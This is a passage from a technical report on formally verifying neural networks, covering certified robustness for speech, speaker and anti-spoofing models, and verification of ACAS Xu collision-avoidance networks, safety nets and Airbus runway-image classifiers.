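Smoothing cannot easily close this gap. Noise with standard deviation σ on a one-second clip has an L2 size of about σ√16,000, or 126σ, while the certified radius is at most 3.2σ, a cap that rises only slowly as more noise samples are drawn. The certified disturbance is therefore at least 32 dB fainter than the noise under which the network must still classify correctly. Certifying a one-second clip against a disturbance 27 dB below the speech would require noise 5 dB louder than the speech. For a five-second clip, the difference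 between noise and certified disturbance grows from 32 to 39 dB.

### Features and clipping

At σ = 0.02, adding noise to the log-mel features certified 68.42% of ESC-50 clips and 91.59% of Speech Commands clips, while adding it to the waveform certified 65.53% and 92.10%. Park and colleagues warn against ranking the two methods by these numbers. A change of 0.02 in a log-mel feature changes the amplitude of one band by about 1%, whether that band is loud or quiet. Waveform noise at the same σ can swamp a quiet band. An attacker with a loudspeaker alters the sound rather than the features, so the waveform certificate is the relevant one for that threat.

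Some programs also process the waveform after adding the noise, for example by clipping it, which limits every value to between −1 and 1. At σ = 0.0025, clipping reduced the certified share by 12.2 percentage points on Speech Commands, to 80.05%, and by 15 points on ESC-50, to 53.70%. The certificates are still valid, but they apply to the network and the clipping step together, so anyone who relies on them has to keep that step.

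Park and colleagues also measured how far the clipped, noisy waveform was from the original. On Speech Commands, the distance was 272 times the size of the noise. Most of that distance probably comes from the clipping itself, because a recording with an average level of 1 has many peaks beyond ±1 that would be cut off even without added noise. The noise has an L2 size of about 0.32, so the distance is about 86, or two thirds of the signal's own size. The lower certified share therefore mainly reflects badly distorted recordings.

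Their figure for peak normalisation, a factor of 351, is harder to explain. They define it as restoring each noisy clip to its original peak, which would change very little at this noise level. The factor is consistent with a program that instead rescales every clip to a peak of 1. Restoring the average level, by contrast, left the size of the disturbance practically unchanged.

### Proofs for recurrent networks

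Deterministic verifiers for speech have mostly dealt with recurrent networks. The usual design, the LSTM (long short-term memory), reads a recording frame by frame. At frame t it updates its memory c by

cₜ = fₜcₜ₋₁ + iₜgₜ.

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and control how much old memory the network keeps and how much new content g it adds. The output is another product, oₜ·tanh(cₜ), with a third gate o. All these values depend on the sound, so the verifier must bound products of uncertain values, as in a transformer's attention layers. The uncertainty can grow even when the gate shrinks the memory. If the old memory lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and the gate f between 0.8 and 0.9, their product lies between 0.72 and 0.99, so the range widens from 0.20 to 0.27.

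Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification*, trace this line of work from POPQORN, a 2019 verifier, to Prover, which Ryou and colleagues published in 2021. A product such as sigmoid(x)·tanh(y) forms a curved surface over the rectangle of possible x and y. Prover encloses this surface between two planes, using linear programming to find the planes with the smallest average distance from the surface at a sample of points. A plane might still cross the surface between those points, so Prover then checks for crossings and shifts the plane where necessary.

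Lin and colleagues' verifier, DeepPrism, chooses the two planes by measuring the solid between them, a box with slanted ends. It minimises a weighted sum of the planes' tilt and the solid's height at the centre, which determines its volume. Minimising the volume gives the same planes as minimising the average distance, apart from sampling error, because a plane's average height over a rectangle equals its height at the centre. This undercuts Lin and colleagues' argument that Prover loses precision by choosing each plane separately. The penalty on tilt is new, and it helps by reducing the range passed to the next step. For example, of two upper planes with a height of 0.5 at the centre, one might reach 0.8 at its highest corner and the flatter one only 0.6.

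Lin and colleagues include the front end in the verification, so the proofs cover altered waveforms. Most of the front end's steps are linear and add no looseness of their own. The exceptions are squaring, which turns amplitude into energy, and the logarithm. The logarithm causes trouble in quiet bands. Suppose a disturbance can change the amplitude in a band by up to 0.0009. If the amplitude is 1, the logarithm of the energy moves by less than 0.002 in either direction. If the amplitude is 0.001, the disturbance can lower it to 0.0001 or raise it to 0.0019, and the logarithm then varies over a range of 5.9.

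Lin and colleagues tested the verifiers on Speech Commands, this time with 35 words, and on a smaller set of spoken digits. These are the shares of clips proved robust:

| Dataset | Disturbance | Prover | DeepPrism | DeepPrism, 16 parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | −100 dB | 44% | 46% | 67% |
| Commands | −90 dB | 14% | 14% | 30% |
| Commands | −80 dB | 3% | 3% | 6% |
| Digits | −90 dB | 86% | 88% | 91% |
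| Digits | −80 dB | 70% | 72% | 85% |

As usually defined, these decibels compare the largest change to any number in the waveform with the recording's peak. At −80 dB, every number may change by up to a ten-thousandth of the peak. At −100 dB, the limit is about a third of the smallest step in a 16-bit file whose peak uses the full range.

The flatter planes help speech very little. DeepPrism proves at most three percentage points more than Prover on these recordings, whereas on one MNIST network it raised the proved share from 45% to 83%. Dividing each rectangle into 16 parts helps more. The verifier fits extra planes to the parts and searches for the best weighted mixture, which is sound as long as every plane stays on its own side of the whole surface. This took about 30 times as long for the commands at −100 dB. The search is also unreliable. When each rectangle was divided into two triangles,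 the proved share for the same commands fell from 46% to 31%, even though the search could still have chosen the original plane.

The spoken-digit proofs may cover louder disturbances than the smoothing certificates. In a clip whose peak is eight times its average level, changing every number by −80 dB produces a disturbance 62 dB below the signal, compared with 66 dB for the largest median radius of Park and colleagues. The networks and words differ, so this does not show that either method is better, but deterministic proofs are not obviously weaker on short recordings. Length is the bigger obstacle. When an MNIST network read each image in seven pieces instead of four, the share of images DeepPrism could prove fell from 83% to 53%, and a spoken sentence at 100 frames a second has hundreds of pieces.

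### The contest's speech benchmark

Ladner and colleagues list smart_turn_multimodal, apparently the speech benchmark of VNN-COMP 2026, with one network, 50 specifications and a time budget that works out to about 100 seconds per specification. Their overview of the benchmarks' applications omits this benchmark, so it is hard to tell from the contest results what a proof on it would mean for a conversation.

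If the network decides whether a speaker has finished, as its name suggests, a natural specification would require the decision to stay the same when the speaker is louder or quieter. Multiplying the waveform by a factor c adds 2·ln c to every log-mel feature, so the specification has one unknown however long the recording is. A verifier may not even be necessary because, as Park and colleagues point out, scaling each recording to a fixed average level gives the network the same input at every volume. This holds unless the speech overloads the microphone or is lost in its background noise.

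### Recognising a speaker

Speaker recognition includes identification, which picks one person from a list, and verification, which decides whether a recording matches a claimed identity. Smoothing suits both because each has a small, fixed set of answers. A verification system typically turns two recordings into embeddings and accepts the claim if they are similar enough, so the vote is between "accept" and "reject". If the system rejects nearly all noisy copies of an impostor's recording, no disturbance within the certified radius can get that recording accepted. *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh et al., 2025) applied smoothing to speaker recognition.

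Earlier work used the same noise as a defence without proving any guarantees. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) combined the noise with a vocoder, a network that reconstructs the waveform from its features. Accuracy averaged 93% under the paper's attacks, compared with 52% for the undefended system. The attacks were designed with full knowledge of the defence, which makes the result more credible, but a stronger attack could still lower the accuracy.

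Neither approach protects against voice cloning. A recording generated to sound like the victim lies far outside the certified radius around any recording of the impostor.

### Detecting synthetic voices

Anti-spoofing networks classify speech as human or synthetic. *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models* (Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues, 2026) bounds how often such a network errs on recordings that are randomly altered or produced by a given speech generator. Like a failure rate for a language model, this bound allows some errors, so it is not a certificate in this report's sense.

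Let Z be the probability that the detector assigns to the correct answer, so that it errs when Z < 1/2. For any positive t, exp(t(1/2 − Z)) is above 1 when the detector errs and above 0 otherwise, so its average is at least the error rate. Kushnir and colleagues estimate this average in several batches of samples, take the largest result and divide it by a safety factor such as 0.9.

The method allows a one-in-a-million chance that a bound is wrong, but the smallest reported bounds are too low to be justified at that confidence. Using 20,000 altered copies of each clip, it bounds the error rate below 1 in 100,000 for 97.7% of clips under a filter that removes high frequencies. But an error that occurs once in 10,000 copies has a 13.5% chance of never appearing among 20,000. Without an assumption about such rare errors, 20,000 correct answers support a bound of only about 7 in 10,000 at the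 stated confidence. The method makes such an assumption when it estimates the variability of the values from the same sample.

A threshold of 1% is less demanding. These are the shares of 300 test clips with a bound below it:

| Change | Range | Share of clips |
|---|---|---|
| Removal of high frequencies | above 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0% |
| Volume | −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% |
| Volume | −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% |
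| Speed | 0.75 to 1.35 times | 84.0% |
| Pitch | up to 6 semitones up or down | 61.3% |
| Background noise | 15–30 dB below the speech | 38.7% |
| Room echo | recorded rooms | 8.7% |

The low shares do not prove that the detector fails in noisy or echoing rooms. A clip also counts as uncertified when the method cannot reach its required confidence, which happened often for these two changes. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell whether a low share comes from a cautious bound or a fragile detector.

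For speech generators, the bound is an upper limit on the share of synthetic clips that pass as human. It ranged from 14% to 52% across six generators and was 33% for the commercial service ElevenLabs. After further training on a tenth of each generator's clips, the range fell to 6–27%, and the bound for ElevenLabs fell to 20%. Five of the six later bounds do not meet the one-in-a-million standard, according to the error probabilities listed beside them.

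Counting errors would give a bound that is easier to interpret and might be tighter, because the exponential average also rises when the detector only narrowly catches a synthetic clip. If 300 of 3,000 synthetic clips passed as human, for example, a standard calculation would bound the true share at about 13%, with the same one-in-a-million risk of being wrong. Either way, the evaluator needs samples from the generator. The method can test a detector on a generator it was not trained on, as Kushnir and colleagues emphasise, but it cannot bound the errors on a generator that has not been built yet.

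### Why a vote fails on transcripts

A transcription model can produce a huge number of different transcripts. Suppose a network transcribes each word of a 20-word sentence correctly in 95% of noisy copies, independently of the other words. It gets the whole sentence right in only 36% of the copies. Smoothing needs one transcript to get more than half of the votes, so it certifies nothing here. Olivier and Raj found the problem to be worse in practice, where 100 noisy copies typically gave 100 different transcripts.

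They replaced the vote on sentences with ROVER, a program from 1997 that aligns several transcripts and picks the most frequent word at each position. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of words one must insert, delete or replace to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words in the correct one. With σ = 0.02, the network DeepSpeech2 had an error rate of 63% on a single noisy copy, 69% with a majority vote over 100 copies and 50% with ROVER over 16. Training on noisy recordings as well reduced it to 12%.

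This defence made attacks much easier to hear. To make the network transcribe a chosen sentence, an attacker needed a disturbance only 8 dB below the speech, compared with 27 dB below it for the undefended network. Attacks that only tried to spoil the transcript, with a disturbance 25 dB below the speech, raised the error rate to 60% instead of 100%. These figures measure resistance to particular attacks and don't guarantee resistance to others.

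Olivier and Raj prove a theorem about transcripts by turning transcription into a yes-or-no question. They fix a reference sentence s, such as the transcript that ROVER returns, and ask whether the transcript of a noisy copy of the audio has a word error rate below k relative to s. The ordinary smoothing theorem applies because the question has two answers. If the answer is yes with probability p > 1/2, it remains yes with probability above 1/2 for every disturbance smaller than σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

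The theorem applies to single noisy transcripts, so although more than half of them stay close to s, ROVER's combined transcript may not. The system could guarantee a close output by returning a sentence only if more than half of the noisy transcripts lie within k word edits of it. If more than half also lie within k edits of s, at least one transcript is within k edits of both, so the returned sentence is at most 2k edits from s. Olivier and Raj mention a related method, center smoothing, but leave open whether it would give a tighter bound.

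They did not certify any recordings because useful confidence takes tens of thousands of runs per sentence, more than they could carry out. The time required depends on the network's speed. A system that transcribes 100 times faster than people speak would need about 17 minutes to process 10,000 copies of a ten-second sentence, which is feasible for a test set but too slow for a voice assistant.

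The certified radius would also be small. At the lower noise level, the noise is mostly 10 to 14 dB below the speech. For a ten-second recording, even if 10,000 noisy copies all agreed, the certificate would cover only disturbances at least 52 to 56 dB below the speech. The targeted attack on that version of the defence needed a much louder disturbance, 14 dB below the speech.

A low word error rate does not guarantee that a transcript keeps the original meaning. A limit of two wrong words in a 20-word instruction to a nurse allows "do not give" to become "do give". For a voice assistant with a fixed list of commands, it would make more sense to certify the command that the system carries out, because there are then only a few possible answers and an ordinary vote can choose among them.

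## What has been proved about aircraft collision-avoidance networks?

ACAS Xu advises an uncrewed aircraft, the "ownship", how to turn when another aircraft, the "intruder", comes near. Its designers started with a model that assigns probabilities to the aircraft's movements and penalties to near-collisions and needless alerts. They solved the model to produce a table with a score for every possible advisory in every situation on a grid. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) puts the raw table at hundreds of gigabytes. Even after thinning by a factor of about 180, the horizontal table exceeds 2 GB, while a current GE Aerospace flight computer has 512 MB of memory.

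Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. Seven quantities describe an encounter, and two of them determine which network to use: the advisory already in force (five possibilities) and the time until the aircraft are no longer separated in altitude (nine values). That makes 5 × 9 = 45 networks. The other five quantities are their inputs:

- ρ, the distance to the intruder in feet
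- θ, the direction of the intruder, measured from the ownship's heading
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's
- v, the ownship's speed in feet per second
- w, the intruder's speed in feet per second.

The five outputs are a score y₀ for "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed, and scores y₁ to y₄ for weak and strong left and right turns. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and about 13,000 parameters. At four bytes per parameter, all 45 networks take up about 2.4 MB.

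### Two of the ten properties

The 2017 paper *Reluplex* stated ten properties that these networks should have. Property 1 concerns a distant intruder that is much slower than the ownship. It requires a low score for "clear of conflict":

if ρ ≥ 55,947.691, v ≥ 1,145 and w ≤ 60, then y₀ ≤ 1,500.

Proving property 1 does not rule out the network advising a turn, because another advisory could have an even lower score.

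Property 3 concerns an intruder straight ahead that is flying towards the ownship. With angles in radians, it says:

if 1,500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1,800, |θ| ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v ≥ 980 and w ≥ 960, then y₀ > min(y₁, y₂, y₃, y₄).

The property therefore requires the network to order a turn. But at these speeds the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second and would meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn of 3° per second moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. The property is worth checking because a network that reported no conflict here would clearly be faulty, but a turn ordered this late would hardly help.

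### From days to seconds

Reluplex is a program that decides logical formulas containing arithmetic, and Christensen and colleagues describe it as the first such solver designed for neural networks. Its results showed that exact verification was possible for networks of this size, though often very slow. According to Ladner and colleagues, the original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished.

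VNN-COMP 2026 checked properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks and each of the other six on one network, which makes 186 problems. A limit of 116 seconds per problem kept the total within six hours. These are the results of all 13 verifiers:

| Verifier | Proved | Counterexamples | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| vibecheck | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CORA | 137 | 47 | 0 |
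| NeuralSAT | 139 | 44 | 0 |
| Bright | 133 | 46 | 0 |
| NNV | 130 | 47 | 0 |
| nnenum | 139 | 44 | 1 |
| SobolBox | 115 | 42 | 0 |
| ACT | 132 | 46 | 3 |
| n2v | 80 | 38 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 54 | 38 | 0 |
| Agate | 85 | 0 | 46 |

(SobolBox samples inputs and searches for the most extreme outputs, so its 115 positive answers are not proofs. Agate's developer blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid.)

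Three verifiers settled every problem and agreed on all the answers. PyRAT took between 1.1 and 2.8 seconds, not counting start-up, on each of the first 45 problems, which appear to be property 1 on each of the networks. Newer hardware explains some of the improvement since 2017, but better bounds and splitting also matter. SuperSimple, which never splits, proved none of those 45 problems. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks* is a tutorial that takes MATLAB users through all of the benchmark's properties.

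A counterexample does not always reveal a danger. Under property 2, "clear of conflict" must not have the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and slow. A network that breaks this rule advises a needless turn. The contest also applies property 3 to networks for aircraft that will stay separated in altitude for a minute or more. In that situation, "clear of conflict" may be the right advice.

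### Why five inputs make the problem tractable

When a network has few inputs, a verifier can split the input ranges instead of individual ReLUs. Halving all five input ranges of a collision-avoidance network gives 2⁵ = 32 smaller boxes, and the bounds are tighter on each box because fewer ReLUs are unstable. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so halving every range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes, or about 10⁹²⁵.

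Having few inputs also limits how many combinations of active and inactive ReLUs can occur. Each ReLU in the first layer switches on at a flat boundary in the five-dimensional input space. The layer has 50 such boundaries, and they divide the space into at most

C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,5) = 2,369,936

regions, where C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose k boundaries out of 50. The 50 ReLUs have 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, about 10¹⁵, but nearly all of them are impossible. With 50 or more inputs, every pattern could occur. Later layers divide the regions further, so a small number of inputs does not guarantee an easy problem, and researchers have constructed hard networks with a single input.

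SobolBox's results also show how much a small input space helps. It found 42 of the 47 counterexamples by sampling and local search. In another 115 cases it reported, without proof, that the property held, and no other tool refuted any of these answers. On safeNLP, which has 30 inputs, it found only 203 of 662 counterexamples.

### What the properties leave out

The ten properties cover only selected situations. The networks accept distances up to 60,760 feet, all angles, and speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. Property 3 applies to about one part in 40 million of that input space by volume, and Property 1 to about one part in 5,000. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still often disagree with the table it is meant to replace. Christensen and colleagues note that formal methods had proved selected properties of such networks, but not agreement with the whole table.

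The properties also don't cover switches between networks. During an encounter, the system changes network whenever it issues a new advisory or the time until vertical separation is lost reaches the next value. Because each property constrains only one network at a time, two networks could satisfy all their properties even if one advised a strong left turn and the next advised a strong right turn from almost the same position.

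Nor does any property require two aircraft that follow the advice to stay apart, which only an analysis of the closed loop can establish.

### Following an encounter over time

To verify the closed loop, a program starts with a set of possible positions and speeds and finds every advisory the network could issue from that set. It then moves the set forward one time step under each advisory and repeats. The number of sets can grow quickly, especially if the pilot has some freedom in carrying out an advisory.

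Bak and Tran found collisions in a closed loop with the early ACAS Xu networks. They started from collisions and traced back to the states that could lead to them. They rounded the networks' inputs to leave a finite number of cases, so they could run the networks instead of bounding their outputs. Where they could not prove safety, they made the rounding finer until they found collisions that also occur without rounding.

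Results are more favourable for HCAS and VCAS, simpler open-source approximations that give horizontal and vertical advice respectively. According to Christensen and colleagues, Julian and Kochenderfer proved in 2019 that these systems avoid collisions under certain assumptions, using bounds on all reachable states. A 2023 comparison of several verification methods for air-to-air collision avoidance concluded that no available tool was both complete and scalable.

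A yearly contest for closed-loop verifiers includes a VCAS problem. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) defines a near mid-air collision as separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. The test starts 25 seconds before the two aircraft would meet horizontally, with the ownship 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descending. The vertical gap must exceed 100 feet at each of the next ten one-second steps.

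For most advisories, VCAS lets the pilot choose among three accelerations. The analysis with the verifier CORA covered two simplified pilots, one who always picks the middle value and one who always picks the value that brings the ownship closest to the intruder.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle acceleration | Worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
| 22.5 | proved | violation |
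| 25.5 | violation | violation |
| 28.5 | violation | violation |

These violations do not meet the definition of a near mid-air collision. When the ten seconds end, the aircraft are still 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so the ownship can pass through the intruder's altitude and be well clear in time.

Four of the five violations also say nothing about the networks, because no advisory could have prevented them. The strongest climb in the model accelerates the ownship upwards at 10.73 feet per second squared. Starting 129 feet above the intruder and descending at 25.5 feet per second, the ownship has a vertical gap after two seconds of at most

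129 − 2 · 25.5 + ½ · 10.73 · 2² = 99.5 feet.

At 28.5 feet per second, the gap is even smaller. Only the violation at 22.5 feet per second was avoidable, because an immediate strong climb would have kept the gap above 105 feet. The benchmark is useful for testing closed-loop verifiers, but its failures are much weaker evidence of unsafe advice than the collisions Bak and Tran found.

### Comparing networks and testing monotonicity

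*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes the new version of the VNN-LIB specification format, which lets users declare networks in a specification "equal" or "isomorphic". Equal networks are copies of the same file, so a specification can compare one network's outputs on two inputs. Isomorphic networks have the same structure but may have different weights, like a network before and after retraining.

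VNN-COMP 2026 had one ACAS Xu benchmark for each relation, with 50 problems each. Judging by its name and the format's intended use, the isomorphic benchmark asks whether two networks f and g give nearly the same outputs:

|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ δ for every x in X.

Bounding the two networks separately gives a loose bound on their difference. If a verifier establishes only that both outputs lie between 0 and 10, those bounds allow a difference anywhere from −10 to 10, even if the networks are identical. If it instead shows that f(x) ≤ 2x + 1 and g(x) ≥ 2x − 1, the x terms cancel, and f(x) − g(x) is at most 2. Roy and colleagues point out that declaring the relation lets a verifier share such deductions between the networks. Before version 2.0, researchers had to merge the networks into one file, which prevented this sharing and meant that the verified file was not the one in use.

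α,β-CROWN settled all 50 isomorphic problems, with 46 proofs and 4 counterexamples. PyRAT proved 40, vibecheck 34 and CORA 28. Specifications of this kind could check that a revised network still behaves like its predecessor, which is useful whenever engineers retrain a network or store its weights with fewer digits.

The monotonic benchmark appears to test whether raising one input always moves an output in the same direction. For example, one might expect the case for "clear of conflict" to grow stronger as a distant intruder moves further away. Four verifiers found counterexamples for all 50 problems, and CORA found them for 47. These results are less serious than they sound, because a trained network only approximates the table and its scores can fluctuate slightly. One tiny change in the wrong direction refutes the specification even if the advisory never changes. A more useful version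 would allow small deviations, or require only that the chosen advisory not change in the wrong direction.

### Safety nets

A safety net guarantees agreement with the table by correcting the network's mistakes. Its builders run the trained network at every grid point and save the table's advisory in a list wherever the network's differs. In flight, the system rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point. If that point is in the list, the system issues the stored advisory. Otherwise, it uses the network's.

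The combined system therefore matches the table at every grid point. This certificate covers a finite set of inputs, so the builders can prove it by testing every one, without computing bounds. Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same complete table. Overfitting, normally a fault in machine learning, is desirable here because the network never has to handle a grid point outside the table.

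They built safety nets for HCAS and VCAS. For comparison, the last row of the table gives the calculated size of a plain list that uses one byte per grid point to store the correct advisory. One MiB is about 1.05 million bytes.

| | HCAS | VCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Average share the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
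| Size of the stored corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Plain list of advisories | 2.05 MiB | 34.8 MiB |

Both systems produce advice in less than a tenth of a millisecond, although they need to do so only once a second. Christensen and colleagues compare the systems' sizes with the 4 GiB that the larger ACAS X table needs, and report a reduction of almost three orders of magnitude for HCAS and slightly more than one for VCAS. But HCAS and VCAS are much smaller problems than ACAS X. A plain list of advisories in a fixed order would give exactly the same advice as the safety net in less than half the space for HCAS and less than a sixth for VCAS. A more compact encoding could shrink the VCAS safety net to an estimated 20 MiB, but storing each advisory in four bits, which is enough for the nine possibilities, would shrink the plain list to about 17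 MiB.

The networks might save space at full scale. HCAS fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second, while ACAS Xu must handle speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu would have about 1.2 billion grid points per network, compared with 53,792 in HCAS. They expect a full-scale safety net to be considerably larger than theirs and present their results as a demonstration of the method.

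The guarantee also provides little information about situations between grid points. HCAS has 41 values for the intruder's direction, which are 9° apart if evenly spaced, so rounding can shift the direction by 4.5°. For an intruder 10,000 feet away, this shifts its position by almost 800 feet, more than the 500-foot horizontal threshold between a near-collision and a miss. The original table-based systems avoid this rounding by interpolating the scores between grid points.

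An earlier safety net from Damour and colleagues (2021) does cover the space between grid points. They divided a reduced version of the ACAS Xu input space, with fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same altitude, into 304,000 boxes. A verifier tried to prove that every advisory the network could issue within a box was consistent with the table. Fast bound propagation handled most boxes, and Reluplex and another exact solver worked on the rest. Any box without a proof went into the safety net. The networks agreed with the table in about 95% to 96% of cases.

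Both designs treat the table's advice as correct by definition. If that advice directs two aircraft towards each other, a perfect safety net will do the same, so the table still needs its own closed-loop analysis.

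## What has been proved about networks that see runways or predict component wear?

A collision-avoidance network takes five physical quantities as input. A network that processes runway images takes a thousand pixels or more, and one that predicts component wear takes hundreds of sensor readings. Verifiers have proved useful statements about small runway and wear networks, but they cannot yet handle the full-size networks that a camera-based landing system would need.

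### The Airbus runway object classifier

While taxiing, pilots steer the aircraft, manage the flight plan and watch for vehicles, people and other aircraft. Airbus filmed 400 flights over two years and is using the video to develop networks that could help them. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applies the verifier Marabou to a prototype network with about 8,000 ReLUs. The network sorts grey 32 × 32-pixel images into four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person and "negative", which means no object. It labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%). Airbus does not intend to use this version in a product.

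The specifications require each correctly labelled image to keep its label under one of three changes. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white).

- Noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε.
- Brightness adds the same number b to every pixel, with b between −β and β.
- Contrast moves every pixel x to μ + c(x − μ), where μ = 0.26 is the average grey level and c lies between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

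| Change | Size | Proved | Counterexample | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | β = 0.1 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0% |
| Brightness | β = 0.5 | 87.3% | 12.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | γ = 0.1 | 96.3% | 3.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | γ = 0.5 | 73.3% | 26.7% | 0% |
| Contrast | γ = 0.9 | 21.0% | 78.7% | 0.3% |
| Noise | ε = 0.05 | 21.4% | 29.6% | 49.0% |
| Noise | ε = 0.1 | 1.3% | 75.6% | 23.2% |

(The contrast figures cover all 1,145 images. The others cover the 1,097 images whose analysis finished within 80 hours.)

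Elboher and colleagues conclude that the classifier is much more vulnerable to noise than to brightness or contrast. It had to be at least as vulnerable to noise as to brightness at the same ε, because a noise ball of radius ε contains every brightness shift of up to ε. The size of the gap is more informative, because noise of 0.1 changed the label of at least three quarters of the images, while a brightness shift five times as large changed the label of only one in eight. The evidence at ε = 0.05 is much weaker, since the robust share could be anywhere from 21% to 70%.

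The brightness results are less realistic than they look because the specification allows pixel values outside the range 0 to 1. A shift of −0.5, for example, takes an average pixel from 0.26 to −0.24. A camera would record 0 instead, and the specification doesn't include the resulting image. Two extra ReLUs per pixel would fix this, because ReLU(z) − ReLU(z − 1) clips z to between 0 and 1.

Contrast proofs took between 19 seconds and 5 minutes on average, depending on γ. Noise proofs took about 5 minutes at ε = 0.05 and 31 minutes at ε = 0.1, not counting queries that reached the time limit of 22,500 seconds (just over six hours).

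With such running times, the order of the queries matters. A network that keeps its label under some combination of noise and brightness change also keeps it under less of either, and a counterexample at one combination is also a counterexample at any larger one. Elboher and colleagues tested each image on a grid of 30 combinations, with five noise levels and six brightness levels. They started with the strongest noise and no brightness change, then lowered the noise by one level after each counterexample and raised the brightness by one level after each proof. Each proof or counterexample settles a whole row or column of the remaining grid, so ten queries are enough if none times out. They deduced 59% of the answers without running the verifier, slightly less than the two thirds that ten queries would allow, probably because a timeout settles no other combination.

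The contrast queries started at γ = 0.5, then moved to 0.7 after a proof or 0.2 after a counterexample, and so on. Choosing values this way took 3,915 queries instead of 10,305.

One specification can let brightness and noise vary together, because both only add to the pixel values. Contrast multiplies the pixel values, so combining it with noise would mean multiplying two unknowns, which most verifiers for ReLU networks do not support. An aircraft taxiing at dusk would encounter all three changes at once.

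### Landing by camera

A vision-based landing system estimates the aircraft's position from pictures of the runway, to supplement or replace radio beams and GPS. Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues (2026), in *LARD 2.0*, describe a three-stage design. One network draws a box around the runway, and a second finds the runway's corners and edges inside the box. The system then uses ordinary geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the corners.

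An error of a few pixels in the image can put the position estimate off by hundreds of metres. In an image 1,024 pixels wide with a 60° field of view, a 45-metre-wide runway 3,000 m away is about 13 pixels wide. If the system judged distance by that width alone, a one-pixel error would shift the estimate by more than 200 m. A proof that limits how far the corners can move would therefore be useful, because geometry could convert that limit into a limit on position error in metres.

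Much of the research uses LARD, a public dataset for landing approach runway detection. The first version, from 2023, combined Google Earth pictures of airports that have a single runway with hand-labelled footage of real landings. The second has about 110,000 synthetic images of 260 large airports, drawn from three virtual globes and two flight simulators. Bougacha and colleagues also define the approaches that the images should cover:

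- The aircraft is between 6,000 m and 280 m from the start of the runway.
- It is at most 3° to either side of the centre line.
- Its path slopes down at between 1.8° and 5.2°.
- Its pitch, roll and yaw stay within set limits, with up to 30° of roll far out and 10° close in.
- The weather is good.

These limits seem to be half of a specification. The other half would be a condition such as "the estimated position is within 20 m of the true one". But verifying that condition would also require a description of what the camera sees from every position. The first-generation proofs don't need this description because they start from a single picture.

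Durand and colleagues' camera-movement proofs worked poorly on runway images, even at 1° of rotation. They trained their runway classifier on LARD and shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels to make verification feasible. They labelled a picture "runway" if the runway covered more than 25 pixels and "no runway" if it covered less than one, and left out everything in between. This excluded the hard cases, in which a runway is just coming into view. Shrinking the pictures also removes the far end of the approach, because at 6,000 m the 45-metre-wide runway is about 7 pixels wide in the large picture and a fifth of a pixel wide in the small one.

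Several of the Airbus researchers have also worked on detectors. *Verification for Object Detection – IBP IoU* (2024) uses interval bounds on the sides of the predicted box to find the smallest overlap with the true runway that those bounds allow. The researchers tested the method on LARD images and handwritten digits. A guaranteed minimum overlap is more useful than a guarantee that the label won't change, but it still covers only small changes to one picture and only the first of the three stages.

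For larger detectors, researchers have used statistical methods. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) enlarges each predicted box by a margin set from labelled examples, so that the box contains the runway in a stated share of cases. The margin can be a fixed number of pixels or a proportion of the box. The choice matters on an approach because five pixels is almost the width of the runway in the image at 6,000 m but hardly noticeable at 280 m. The method works with a detector of any size, but its guarantee is an average over images like the examples, and the failure rate could be much higher at an unusual airport.

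Other work monitors the network in flight. Four runway corners give eight image coordinates, but the aircraft's position and attitude have only six unknowns, which leaves two equations for checking whether the corners are consistent with each other. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) credits earlier work with a geometric check like this and proposes monitoring the network's internal features as well. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) bases its checks on how uncertain each prediction is. Such checks can catch errors that no proof covers, but the geometric check would miss wrong corners that happen to fit another aircraft position.

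*Mechanistic Interpretability* also states that formal analysis cannot be applied directly to behaviour a network has learned from data. This is fair for the vision transformer studied there, which is far larger than the networks verifiers can handle completely, but the Airbus proofs show that it does not hold for all networks.

### Taxiing with a generator in place of the camera

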